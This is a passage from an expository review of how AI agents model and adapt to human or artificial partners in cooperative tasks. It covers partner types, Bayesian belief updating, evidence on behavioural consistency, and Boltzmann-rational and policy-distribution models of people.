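Even with only two types on the list in this example, the partner is hard to identify because the only informative action may do permanent damage. But the AI may not need to know λ. If lasting cooperation is worth more than anything it could gain by playing D, it should play C with either type. A history-dependent model can therefore be useful without identifying the partner, provided that the list is short and the same action is best with every type on it.

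### What else the AI takes for granted

Researchers who assume a fixed partner usually make several other assumptions, and the method can fail if any of them is false, even when the partner does stay fixed.

One assumption is that the AI's own behaviour does not change the partner's policy. Suppose an AI that usually steps aside in a narrow passage sees its partner step aside nine times in ten. The best response to such a partner is to walk straight on. But if the partner was only returning a courtesy, they may stop stepping aside once the AI walks straight on, and the estimate will be wrong because it was made while the AI usually gave way. A history-dependent type could capture this courtesy, but only if the AI has one on its list. Methods for partners who adapt start by including such types.

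The AI also assumes that the partner's true type is on its list of candidates. Albrecht and colleagues state this as a formal condition of their results on correct beliefs. If the true type is missing, the AI can become confident in a wrong one, because its probabilities must add up to 1. Albrecht and Stone note that the AI cannot tell from these probabilities that the list is wrong.

The usual methods also require the AI to see what its partner does. This is easy in an on-screen kitchen, but in robot soccer a player sees the ball change speed and direction and has to infer that somebody passed it. Mistakes in identifying actions weaken the evidence. If the AI confuses onions and plates one time in ten, it will seem to see a type A cook fetch an onion 74% of the time instead of 80%, and a type B cook 34% of the time instead of 30%. Seeing an onion fetched then multiplies the odds of type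 A by about 2.2 instead of 2.7, and an AI that ignores its errors will become too confident too quickly. The partner may also know things that the AI doesn't. A poker player with a fixed strategy will bet on one hand and fold the next, and an observer who can't see the cards may mistake this for a change of strategy.

Albrecht and Stone observe that methods which forecast actions from past actions mostly work the same way whether the players' goals agree or conflict. Methods that infer intentions, however, depend on whether the goal is shared. If both cooks want to serve soup, one who stands in front of the serving counter is probably waiting for it, but if they are rivals, that cook may be blocking the way. Whether the goal is shared also affects what counts as a good response, because the policy that earns the AI the most reward may not help a partner who wants something else.

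### How constant are people?

On the memoryless reading, the odds of each action are the same every time a person returns to the same state, which can be tested. Psychologists have long argued about whether people behave consistently over time and across situations, a related question that Walter Mischel raised in 1968.

A person can follow a fixed policy and still behave differently in different situations, such as being loud at parties and silent in libraries. Sherman (2011), in *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior*, remarks that there is little evidence of anyone always showing the same behaviour, outside severe mental illness or coma. But Sherman also describes research on "if … then" patterns, in which a person reliably does one thing in one kind of situation and something else in another. Such a pattern is essentially a policy, and the research found these patterns reasonably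 stable for the behaviours and situations it covered.

Some behaviour stays much the same for years. In *Behavioral stability across time and situations*, Weisbuch, Slepian and colleagues found that medical students' nonverbal behaviour was consistent between their first-year and third-year tests of clinical skills, but their verbal behaviour was not.

People's behaviour is moderately consistent over a few weeks. Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010), in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, asked 202 students on four occasions to describe a situation from the previous day. The students then sorted 67 descriptions of behaviour, such as appearing relaxed or trying to take control, by how well each fitted what they had done. The average correlation between two of a student's own reports was 0.41, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Reports paired without regard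 to who wrote them correlated at 0.23, because some behaviours are common or rare in nearly everyone, so only the difference between the two figures reflects individual constancy.

Students whose four situations were more alike also reported behaving more consistently, with a correlation of 0.66, as would be expected if people follow policies that depend on the state. However, the students rated both the situations and their own behaviour, which could have inflated the correlation. When independent judges rated the situations from the students' short written descriptions, the correlation fell to 0.33.

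What an observer sees may also differ from what the person responds to. Sherman recounts an earlier laboratory study in which people twice sat on a couch with a stranger for five minutes. The two situations were nominally the same, but people behaved more consistently if they saw them as similar. An AI could likewise record the same kitchen state twice when the cook sees two different situations.

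A person's individual actions vary much more than their averages. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 occasions, about 84 each. Each person's average level was stable, but single responses were rarely highly consistent. A fixed policy that involves chance would produce the same result. For example, a cook who has an 80% chance of fetching onions on each trip may not fetch them on the next one, but will fetch them on about 80 trips in a hundred. However, averages would also be stable if a person's habits drifted back and forth, so stable averages are only weak evidence that the policy stays fixed.

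Over an even shorter period, Funder and Colvin (1991) filmed 140 students in three laboratory settings. According to Sherman, students who were more expressive than others while getting to know someone also tended to be more expressive in a debate, with a correlation of 0.53. The students were more expressive on average in the debate, but their ranking relative to each other tended to stay the same. An AI could use this ranking to predict which of two partners will gesture more, but not how much either will gesture.

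Most of this evidence is about how people do things, but an AI in a kitchen needs to predict what the cook will choose to do. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter that draws on Funder and Colvin's work, says that expressive behaviour, such as how loudly a person talks, is likely to be consistent, while goal-directed behaviour depends more on the situation. Fetching an onion is goal-directed, and the cook's situation includes what the AI has been doing. The findings therefore support the assumption of constancy less well for the cook's choices than for the cook's manner.

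### Twenty games in a quarter of an hour

Experiments in which people play repeatedly with the same partner test the assumption more directly. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents software for building such experiments and reports trials of it in two games. In one, 23 people each played 20 episodes of Overcooked in the Cramped Room layout with an AI whose policy never changed. The session took about 15 minutes.

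The humans' play changed over the 20 episodes, but the team's score alone would not reveal this because it showed no significant change. Over time the humans delivered a growing share of the dishes. They seemed to prefer carrying soup to the counter over loading onions into the pot, even though this did not raise the score. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the score hid any improvement in the humans' play because the AI could do most of the work alone.

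Because the AI's policy was fixed, a trend in the human's share of deliveries suggests that the person's action probabilities changed. If the human had also followed a fixed memoryless policy, and every game had started in the same way, each episode would have been a new draw from the same distribution, and the share would have varied by chance with no trend. A trend also fits poorly with the idea that the human is an unrelated new type in each episode, because an AI that started afresh every time would discard information about how its partner's habits were changing.

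Another 18 pairs of humans played the same game together, and their scores improved steadily. Each pair had to work out a shared strategy from scratch, and one or both players may have changed how they played.

The other game was Slime Volleyball, a fast game in which each player tries to keep a ball from landing on their side. Twenty people played 30 points each against an AI, and 11 pairs of humans played each other. McDonald and Gonzalez measured how long each rally lasted and found little or no improvement, which they attribute to the difficulty of the game and the short practice. This result isn't good evidence that the players' policies stayed fixed, since the kitchen results show that people can change what they do without their scores changing.

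McDonald and Gonzalez present both studies as demonstrations of their software, not as definitive psychological experiments. The samples are small, and the cooking game used a single layout and a single AI. Even so, the division of labour in the cooking game shifted within 15 minutes, while the medical students' nonverbal behaviour was consistent over two years. Whether a partner stays constant depends on the kind of behaviour and on whether the person has a reason to change it, as well as on the length of the interaction.

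Many studies don't follow people for long enough to detect such a shift. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on how people and AI systems work together. It classed 23 as single-shot designs, in which neither side adapts. The AI adapted to the person in 8, the person adapted to the AI in 12, and both adapted in only 7. Only 11 of the 50 observed people beyond a single episode. The review aimed to cover the range of methods rather than every study, so these proportions may not hold for the field as a whole.

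Moghaddam and Alipour point out that a single-shot design can't reveal effects that develop over time, such as mutual adaptation or the gradual loss of a person's own skills. The Overcooked players would have looked constant in such a study, because a single game shows only one division of labour.

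## How can an AI tell which type of partner it has?

An AI that starts from a list of types can often find the one that best fits its partner after only a few actions, as Albrecht and Stone point out. To do this, it needs a suitable list and a way to compare the types with the partner's actions.

### Where the list of types comes from

An expert can write the types by hand, or a program can generate them from the rules of the task before anybody has played. Albrecht and colleagues used programs to do this for games in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions. One program evolved decision trees that choose an action based on the other player's last three moves. It selected trees for high payoffs and for being different from the rest, because without the second criterion the trees tended to become nearly identical. Near-identical types are of little use because the AI has to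 plan for each of them but can hardly tell them apart.

If recordings of people exist, a program can sort them into groups and treat each group as a type. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues did this in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014), for a task in which a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. They expected people to have many small preferences but only a few overall strategies. Eighteen people each gave three demonstrations, in which the person and the robot swapped jobs so that people could show how they wanted the drilling done. A type here therefore describes how the two partners' actions fit together, including what the person would like the robot to do.

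The sorting program describes each group by a table that gives the probability of each action following each other action. It begins with random tables and repeats two steps:

1. It assigns every demonstration to the group whose table makes that demonstration most probable.
2. It recalculates each group's table by counting which actions followed which in the group's demonstrations.

The program stops when the assignments no longer change. A simplified example shows how this separates people. It ignores which screw is involved and uses P for placing and D for drilling. One person works in the order PPPDDD and another in the order PDPDPD. In a group of people like the first, P is followed by P two times in three and by D one time in three, and D is always followed by D. That table gives PPPDDD a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 1 × 1, or about 0.15, once the first action is known. It gives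 PDPDPD a probability of zero, because nobody in the group placed a screw after drilling one. The other group's table gives PDPDPD a probability of 1 and PPPDDD a probability of zero.

The program must also decide how many groups there are. More groups can always fit the data more closely, and with 54 groups every demonstration could have its own. Nikolaidis and colleagues tried every number from 2 to 10, with 20 random starts for each, and scored each result by how well it fit the data, minus a penalty for complexity (the Bayesian information criterion). With six possible actions, for example, each extra group adds 30 probabilities to estimate, which raises the penalty for 54 demonstrations by 15 × ln 54, or about 60. So an extra group is worth adding only if it makes the demonstrations at least e⁶⁰ times as probable.

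The program found two types. "Safe" people wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and "efficient" people wanted each screw drilled straight away. An expert who did not know how the program worked labelled the participants by hand, and the program's labels matched the expert's 96.5% of the time. The sorting was easy because the two strategies differ sharply.

For each type, the program then learned a reward function by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for rewards that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. The program guesses a set of rewards, computes the best policy for them, and adjusts the rewards to bring the task features that policy produces closer to those in the demonstrations. A reward function can guide the robot even in states that nobody demonstrated. In simulations where the person placed screws more and more randomly, the robot's performance stayed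 the same, while a robot trained only on the person's own demonstrations got worse. Nikolaidis and colleagues simulated this randomness because the real participants mostly placed the screws exactly as they had in their demonstrations.

Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, identified types of team from Carroll and colleagues' recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked. They reduced each game to a sequence of steps, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and grouped similar sequences. Each type describes how a whole team works, and their AI tries to follow the same strategy as its partner. In an online study with 125 people, teams served significantly more orders with this AI than with a non-adaptive one in two of five kitchens. In the other three, the policies trained for different strategies may have been too similar to each other,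 and to the non-adaptive agent's policy, for adapting to help. In some simulations, agents with matching strategies scored worse than agents with different ones, so recognizing a partner's strategy isn't enough to decide how to respond to it.

### Recognizing a new worker's type

In the screw task, the robot formed its belief about a new worker's type from three demonstrations before the work began. Nikolaidis and colleagues also showed that a robot could infer the type during the work. The robot held a large box while a person refinished its two sides, and earlier demonstrations had produced two types, left side first and right side first. In one trial, the person first walked to the right, which raised the robot's belief in "right side first", but the robot kept the box still. The person then moved left, and the robot presented the left side once its belief in "left side first" was high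 enough.

In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015), Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported a larger experiment with the same kind of task. They collected demonstrations from 15 people, and their program found four types of partner, which differed in whether the person wanted the box on the left or the right and whether they wanted it tilted and lowered. Another 36 people then did the task in three ways: giving the robot spoken commands, working with a robot that used types and rewards an expert had written, and working with one that had learned both from the demonstrations.

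The analysis covered 30 participants. On average, the task took 103 seconds with the learned types, 111 with the expert's types and 107 with spoken commands. These differences were not statistically significant, but the times varied much less with the learned types than with spoken commands (a standard deviation of 8 seconds against 33). Spoken commands were faster when the person stood at the far left, where a few simple movements put the box in place. The robot with learned types was faster at two of the other three positions. Participants found it hard to work out which commands would turn the box the right way.

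Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it inferred their type than when they commanded it. This comparison is weak because a robot that waits for commands has little chance to anticipate anything. Participants also found the robot with learned types more responsive than the one with the expert's types. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest this is because the expert grouped people only by where the box ended up, while the program used the whole sequence of actions. The experiment did not include a robot that acted on its own without inferring a type, so it does not show how much the inference contributed.

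Every participant worked from four positions, and what they wanted from the robot depended on where they stood, so the same person could be a different type in the next trial. The type only had to stay constant until the box was finished.

### Matching a person to a trained agent

A library of trained agents can also serve as the list of partner types. Li, Ni and colleagues, in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, built one for Team Space Fortress, a game in which two spaceships try to destroy a fortress as many times as they can in a minute. The fortress opens its shield only when it fires, so one player, the bait, draws its fire while the other, the shooter, attacks from behind.

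Li and colleagues created 13 bait policies and 11 shooter policies. They trained some by reinforcement learning with various rewards, wrote others as rules, and based the rest partly on recordings of people. They then paired every bait with every shooter and recorded the average scores in a table. For example, one bait destroyed the fortress 8.1 times a minute with one shooter but 2.3 times with another. The second shooter did better with a different bait.

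When a person plays as the shooter, the AI calculates how likely each of the 11 shooter policies would be to produce the person's recent actions. It picks the policy that fits best and plays as the bait that scored highest with that policy. This assumes that a person who plays like one of the shooter policies will also do well with that policy's best partner.

Li and colleagues first tested the assumption with agents that never adapted, using 54 usable sessions. For each pair, they measured how closely the person's play resembled that of the agent's best partner in the table. The closer the resemblance, the higher the team scored. The correlation was 0.64 for human baits and 0.83 for human shooters, for whom resemblance accounted for 70% of the variance in team scores. Part of this relationship may reflect skill, though, because the shooters that make the best partners also have some of the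 highest average scores.

A second experiment produced usable data from 71 people, who each played 15 games. The adaptive AI chose its policy for each game from the person's play in the previous one. Li and colleagues compared it with an AI that kept one randomly chosen policy throughout and an AI that picked a new policy at random for every game. They treated the first five games as practice and left them out of the analysis.

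- With human shooters, the adaptive AI's teams scored 42.3% more than teams with the randomly changing AI. They also beat teams with the fixed AI in games 6 to 8, but over all ten games that advantage was not significant.
- With human baits, the adaptive AI had no significant advantage over either alternative. It identified most of them as the same type, so it chose the same shooter policy 90% of the time.

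Li and colleagues give two possible explanations for the result with baits. People may play that role in much the same way, which would leave the AI little to adapt to, or the library may not represent how they differ.

A library of agents can also produce new training partners. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* trains a neural network on recordings of agents playing Overcooked. The network turns each recording into a point, placing similar ways of playing close together, and a program divides the points into groups. The network can then imitate a partner from any group, and the AI practises with these imitations. In games with 119 people, the AI scored significantly higher than two other agents that had also trained with varied partners. According to the paper, the AI can be expected to cope only with partners who resemble those in the training data.

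### Updating a belief with Bayes' rule

The standard way to compare types is Bayes' rule. Let b(θ) be the AI's current belief that the partner is of type θ. When the partner takes action h in state s, the new belief is:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · π(h | s, θ) / Σ b(θ*) · π(h | s, θ*)

The denominator is a sum over every type θ* on the list. For a history-dependent type, the whole history replaces s. Fern and colleagues' assistant made the same calculation for goals instead of types.

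In the kitchen example, a type A cook fetches an onion with probability 0.8 and a type B cook with probability 0.3. Suppose the AI starts with equal beliefs and sees an onion fetched. Multiplying each starting belief by the probability of fetching an onion gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for type A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for type B. These add up to 0.55, so the belief in type A becomes 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. Now suppose the same state occurs twice more, and the cook fetches another onion and then a plate.

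| Actions seen so far | Belief in type A | Belief in type B | Chance of an onion next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| onion | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| onion, onion | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| onion, onion, plate | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The last column averages the two types' forecasts, weighted by the AI's beliefs. After all three actions, the average is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.64. A plate is stronger evidence for type B than an onion is for type A, because type B is 3.5 times as likely as type A to fetch a plate, while type A is only about 2.7 times as likely as type B to fetch an onion. The order of the three actions doesn't affect the final belief, because both types are memoryless.

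The AI can identify its partner's type faster when the types behave more differently. If the cook is type A, each action multiplies the odds in favour of A by a geometric average of about 1.7, so the AI would typically need about six actions to go from equal beliefs to 95% confidence. If the two types fetched onions with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 instead, it would need about 150 actions.

Researchers often change the rule so that recent actions count for more, in case the partner changes strategy. Li and colleagues consider only recent actions and choose the type that makes them most probable. Bayes' rule would favour the same type given the same actions and equal starting beliefs. Zhao and colleagues measure, for each type, how much less probable each action was than that type's most probable action. In the kitchen example, the plate counts against type A by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and each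 onion counts against type B by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If all three actions count equally, type A gets a weight of 0.57. If each action counts half as much as the one after it, type A's weight drops to 0.33, and the AI favours type B because the cook has just fetched a plate.

### Correct predictions without the correct type

Bayes' rule eventually leads to accurate predictions if the partner keeps one type, that type is on the list, and every type on the list starts with a probability above zero. More precisely, Albrecht and colleagues prove that, for any margin of error ε, the AI's probabilities for everything that may happen in the rest of the game eventually stay within a factor of about 1 ± ε of the true ones.

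In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved a theorem for players who repeat the same game. They assumed that a player never gives zero probability to something that can happen. Albrecht and colleagues extended the theorem to games in which the state changes, such as Overcooked, by treating the environment as an extra player whose "actions" are the changes of state.

The starting probability of the true type limits how badly the AI can predict the partner. In the kitchen example, the sequence onion, onion, plate has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under type A and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 under type B. The AI began with equal beliefs, so its probability for the sequence was the average of the two, about 0.096. This average can't be less than half of 0.128, because it is half of type A's probability plus half of type B's. In general, if the true type starts with probability *p*, the AI's probability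 for the partner's whole sequence of actions is at least *p* times the sequence's probability under the true type, however long the game lasts.

This limits how often the AI can predict badly. Suppose the AI always gave the partner's actual action a probability 10% lower than the true type did. After seven actions, its probability for the whole sequence would be 0.9⁷, or 0.48, times the true type's, which is impossible if *p* is one half. If *p* were 1/1,000, this could go on for 65 actions. This limit doesn't determine when the bad predictions will come, since two types may behave identically for a long time before they differ.

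An AI can predict its partner's actions well without knowing the partner's type. Suppose two types of cook differ only in how they handle tomatoes. In a kitchen without tomatoes, the AI will never learn which type it has, but it can predict every action equally well by assuming either one. Once cooperation has ended, the same is true of the partner who may never forgive.

The theorem covers only situations that can arise from how the AI actually plays, so an AI that always steps aside in a narrow passage may still be wrong about what its partner would do if the AI didn't.

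### Why the starting belief can have lasting effects

If the AI had started with a belief of only 0.1 in type A, the same three actions would have raised it to 0.18 instead of 0.67. More observations would eventually remove the difference. Albrecht and colleagues used 78 small games to test whether the starting belief, or *prior*, matters for more than a short time. In each game, two players repeatedly chose between two actions, and each player ranked the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4. The AI's partners were all computer programs, and its list of ten types always included the partner's true type. The researchers compared ten ways of setting the prior.

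The AI often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually in fewer than 20. Yet the prior often had a significant effect on the AI's average payoff much later, in games of up to 10,000 rounds. Different priors led the AI to make different opening moves, and by the time it knew the partner's type, the partner was already reacting to those moves. The two players then settled into different patterns of play.

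This explanation holds only if the partner has a history-dependent policy. In these games, a memoryless partner would have behaved the same way whatever the AI's opening moves were, so a bad start would have hurt the AI for only a few rounds.

The size of the effect also depended on how many moves ahead the AI planned. If the AI looks only one or two moves ahead, the same opening move may seem best for both types, so the prior makes no difference. If it looks further ahead, it may see that the types will behave differently later and choose its opening move according to which type it considers more likely, so the prior has a greater effect. If it looks far enough ahead, it can also find a way to return the game to a better pattern once it knows the true type, which reduces the effect again. Planning that far is often impractical because the computing time grows exponentially with the number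 of moves.

Some priors were consistently better than equal probabilities. One gave more weight to types with which the AI could earn a high payoff, and it increased the AI's payoff. Each type's weight was calculated by taking what the AI would earn over the first few rounds if it played optimally with that type, then raising that figure to the tenth power. If the AI could earn 15 points with one type and 12 with another, the first would start with about nine times the probability of the second. A prior based on the partner's payoff increased that payoff and made the results fairer. Giving nearly all the probability to a random half of the types had no consistent effect, so the benefit did not come simply from concentrating on fewer types.

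Neither of these priors was based on evidence about which types were common. Albrecht and colleagues think the priors worked because the AI opened as if it had met a favourable partner. The game went as planned if it had, and otherwise the AI soon discovered the partner's true type and changed its play, though it didn't always recover its early losses.

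## How can the next action be predicted without a list of types?

Preparing a list of types takes work, whether the list comes from an expert, recordings of people or a library of trained agents. An AI without such a list may still have the task's reward function. It can then predict people's actions by assuming that they tend to do what earns a high reward.

### The noisy-rational model

The most common version of this assumption is the *Boltzmann model*, also called noisy rationality. Fern and colleagues used it for their assistants' initial estimate of the user. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the person. A larger β means fewer mistakes, and if β is 0, every action is equally likely.

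*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the formula from a few axioms. The main one is that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values. Let f(d) be that ratio when the difference is d. If an onion is worth d more than a plate, and a plate is worth c more than waiting, then the onion is f(d) × f(c) times as likely as waiting. This ratio must also equal f(d + c), because the onion is worth d + c more than waiting. If better actions are always more likely, only an exponential function satisfies f(d + c) = f(d) × f(c), so f(d) = e^(βd).

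Pitis warns that the axiom fails when actions are similar. Suppose a cook values an onion and a plate equally, so the model gives each a probability of one half. Adding a second onion dispenser next to the first gives the model three equally good actions, so the predicted probability of an onion rises to two thirds, although the cook's preferences have not changed. Pitis proposes the axioms as rules for designing artificial agents, not as a description of people.

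### Four mornings on the slower route

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates a more serious problem for an AI that watches its partner. A person can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. Most observers would expect route A on the fifth day, yet the Boltzmann model still predicts route B.

Suppose the routes take 12, 10 and 14 minutes, each minute costs one point, and β is 0.5. The model then gives route A a probability of 0.24, route B 0.67 and route C 0.09. It gives four days in a row on route A a probability of only about 0.4%, but even after those four days, its forecast for the fifth day is the same as for the first.

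The reason is that the Boltzmann model describes the person by a single memoryless policy π. The probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is then a product, with one factor π(h | s) for each action and one factor for each change of state. To predict the next action, the AI divides the probability of the sequence that includes this action by the probability of the sequence so far:

P(hₜ | s₁, h₁, …, sₜ) = P(s₁, h₁, …, sₜ, hₜ) / P(s₁, h₁, …, sₜ) = π(hₜ | sₜ)

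Every earlier factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the prediction depends only on the current state and not on the person's past actions.

This argument requires the AI to know the person's reward already. Fern and colleagues' assistants did not know the user's goal, so they learned from what they saw. An AI could similarly conclude that the commuter enjoys the view on route A. But if it allows the reward to be almost anything, it can explain any behaviour as a preference. Laidlaw and Dragan note that learning such a flexible reward amounts to imitation learning, which needs a lot of data about the person.

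*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a separate β for each state, so that a person can be careful in one situation and careless in another, but reports only preliminary results. If the AI knows these constants in advance, its forecast still has the problem of depending only on the current state. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that the Boltzmann model describes only a person's failure to choose the best action, not learning or exploration.

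### A probability for every policy

Laidlaw and Dragan solve this by assuming that the person chooses a policy once, instead of making a fresh random choice each time. In a simplified version of their example, each commuter adopts one favourite route, with the same probabilities as before, then takes it on 90% of days and each of the other routes on 5%. After each day, the AI uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which route is the favourite.

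| Days on route A so far | Chance of route A next, Boltzmann model | Chance of route A next, choice of policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

The full model, the *Boltzmann policy distribution*, covers every memoryless policy, not just three. It makes the probability of a policy π proportional to e^(βJ(π)), where J(π) is the expected total of discounted rewards under that policy. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a slightly inefficient habit still has a reasonable chance. The AI predicts the next action by averaging over all policies, each weighted by how well it fits the person's past actions:

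P(hₜ | s₁, h₁, …, sₜ) = ∫ π(hₜ | sₜ) · p(π | s₁, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁) dπ

This is the same calculation as with a list of types, except that the list is infinite. The list includes every memoryless partner, but Laidlaw and Dragan caution that the predictions may be poor for someone whose play is very far from optimal.

The AI also needs a starting assumption about how consistent people are, before it considers rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan use a *base distribution*, which draws the action probabilities for each state separately and has a setting, α, that controls how random the policies are. With α = 0.2, most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state. If rewards are ignored in a game with six actions, seeing a player take an action once raises its predicted probability in that state from 17% to 55%, compared with 29% if α were 1. Laidlaw and Dragan chose 0.2, which also gave the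 best predictions of real players.

The AI can use the rewards to predict a person's actions in one state from their actions in another. If a person starts to walk round an obstacle on the right, the AI can expect them to keep going that way, because turning back halfway would earn less reward.

### Training a network to produce policies

No computer can list every policy, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. The network takes the current state and a list of random numbers, z, and returns a probability for each action. Each value of z gives a different policy, which the network follows in every state as long as z stays the same.

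This was tested in a small grid world where a player carries apples from a tree to a basket, with an obstacle in between. Two random numbers were enough. After training, one controlled which way the player went round the obstacle on the way to the tree, and the other controlled which way it went round on the way back. The tests in Overcooked used 1,000 numbers.

Training has to make the policies both good and varied. If it rewarded only good play, the network could ignore z and always produce the best policy. Training therefore maximizes the average of βJ(π) plus the entropy of the network's policies. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can improve the rewards, but the entropy is hard to compute because the network can produce policies without giving their probabilities.

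Laidlaw and Dragan estimate the entropy with another network, the *discriminator*, which learns to distinguish the generated policies from policies drawn from the base distribution. It gives each policy a score d(π). If the network produces a policy with probability density q and the base distribution produces it with density p, the best possible score is ln(q/p). If q is eight times p, that score is ln 8, or about 2.1.

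The average score d(π) of the network's policies equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's distribution and the base distribution. The entropy is a constant minus this divergence, so the network can maximize the average of βJ(π) − d(π) instead. This objective rises when the policies earn high rewards and falls when the network produces the same few policies too often. The discriminator is given only ten states and actions from each policy, because with longer samples it could tell the two sources apart too easily and training became unstable.

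To predict a particular person, the AI must find out which values of z fit that person's actions. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods:

- *Mean-field variational inference* keeps a mean and a spread for each number in z and adjusts them after every action. It is slow, and it can represent only one cluster of likely values. If the person's actions fit either z = −2 or z = 2 but nothing in between, a single bell curve can't express that.
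- The other method never estimates z. Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies, simulated a game with each, and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the next action from the game so far. To predict well, it has to use earlier actions as evidence about which policy is playing, which is also what Bayes' rule does.

### How well it predicted people

Laidlaw and Dragan tested these methods on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked in three kitchens. Each recording lasted about three minutes, or 1,200 steps, and the models had to predict each action from the ones before it. Neither the Boltzmann model nor a policy trained through self-play did better than random guessing in any kitchen. The policy distribution, used with the transformer, predicted people nearly as well as behaviour cloning did. The behaviour-cloning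 model had learned from other people's games in the same kitchens, while the policy distribution used only the game's rules and rewards.

However, most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing, so a model could score well by predicting inaction. This is why a version that ignored rewards and started from random policies seemed to rival behaviour cloning. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded the "stay" actions, this version did badly, while the Boltzmann model improved. The policy distribution and behaviour cloning still predicted best, with behaviour cloning slightly more accurate. Part of the Boltzmann model's failure therefore came from people pausing when an efficient player would keep moving.

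Laidlaw and Dragan also trained AI partners with each human model and tested them with a simulated person cloned from separate recordings. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model in all three kitchens. Surprisingly, partners that could remember the person's earlier actions did little better than those that could not. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory may be harder to train. The simulated person may also have given partners with memory little to adapt to, since it was a single memoryless policy fitted to many people's games and so may have lacked any one player's habits.

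After these 2022 results, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models in their work on a Minecraft assistant, but did not include the policy distribution. They measured each model's *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the action the person took. Lower values mean better predictions. They also measured how quickly each model could build a house alone.

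| Human model | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on rewards (close to the Boltzmann model) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning for rewards (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15%, and 12.23 means about one in 200,000. The models based only on rewards built much faster than people and gave almost no probability to many things that people did. Behaviour cloning predicted people well but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated. The combined model, piKL, searches for moves that earn high rewards but favours those a person would be likely to make. It predicted people almost as well as behaviour cloning and built at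 about the same speed as people.

The cloned models learned from only 18 games played by five people. A researcher who can collect even that much data has less reason to predict people's actions from rewards alone.

### Learning how to update

Laidlaw and Dragan's transformer learned to use evidence about a partner by practising on simulated partners. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced MeLIBA, a complete agent built on this principle.

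MeLIBA's *encoder* is a network that turns the game so far into a short numerical summary of the partner. Some of the numbers describe the partner's "character", which stays the same throughout the game. Others describe its "mental state", which can change at every step and might record how often the AI has given way. The encoder returns a mean and a spread for each number, so the summary also shows how uncertain the AI is. A *decoder* uses the summary to predict the partner's remaining actions, and a policy network uses it to choose the AI's own.

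During training, MeLIBA plays with many randomly drawn partners. Its encoder learns to maximize the average log-probability of the partner's later actions minus the divergence between the new summary and the previous one, so the previous summary acts as the prior for the next. Zintgraf and colleagues do not specify what the numbers in the summary should mean.

Bayes' rule maximizes an expression of the same form. In the kitchen example, the AI starts with equal beliefs in types A and B and sees the cook fetch an onion, which type A does with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3. The expression is the average log-probability of the onion under the new belief, minus the new belief's divergence from the old one. Leaving the belief in type A at 0.5 gives −0.71, and raising it to 1 gives −0.92. The highest value, −0.60, comes at 0.73, the same belief that Bayes' rule gave.

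MeLIBA only approximates this calculation. It learns to predict later actions instead of scoring the latest one, and its beliefs are always bell curves. Its updates also depend on its training, so they may be wrong for a partner unlike any it trained with. Updating is fast, though, because the encoder doesn't have to compare the partner with every possible policy.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested MeLIBA in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each would prefer the other to swerve. The AI faced one of three opponents, which swerved after the AI had swerved once, twice or three times in a row, respectively. MeLIBA learned to represent the opponent with two numbers, a fixed one for its character and a changing one for its mental state. The first number differed between the three opponents within a step or two of play, and the second matched the count of swerves.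 A version without the changing number couldn't learn the game properly.

In another test, two players collected coloured coins on a grid, and the AI did best if it left its partner's preferred colour alone. MeLIBA averaged 10.1 points. An agent that had memory but did not learn to predict its partner averaged 7.7, and one that could not adapt averaged 1.3. This time, leaving out the changing number made no significant difference, even though one of the partners alternated between colours. All partners in both games followed rules the researchers had written.

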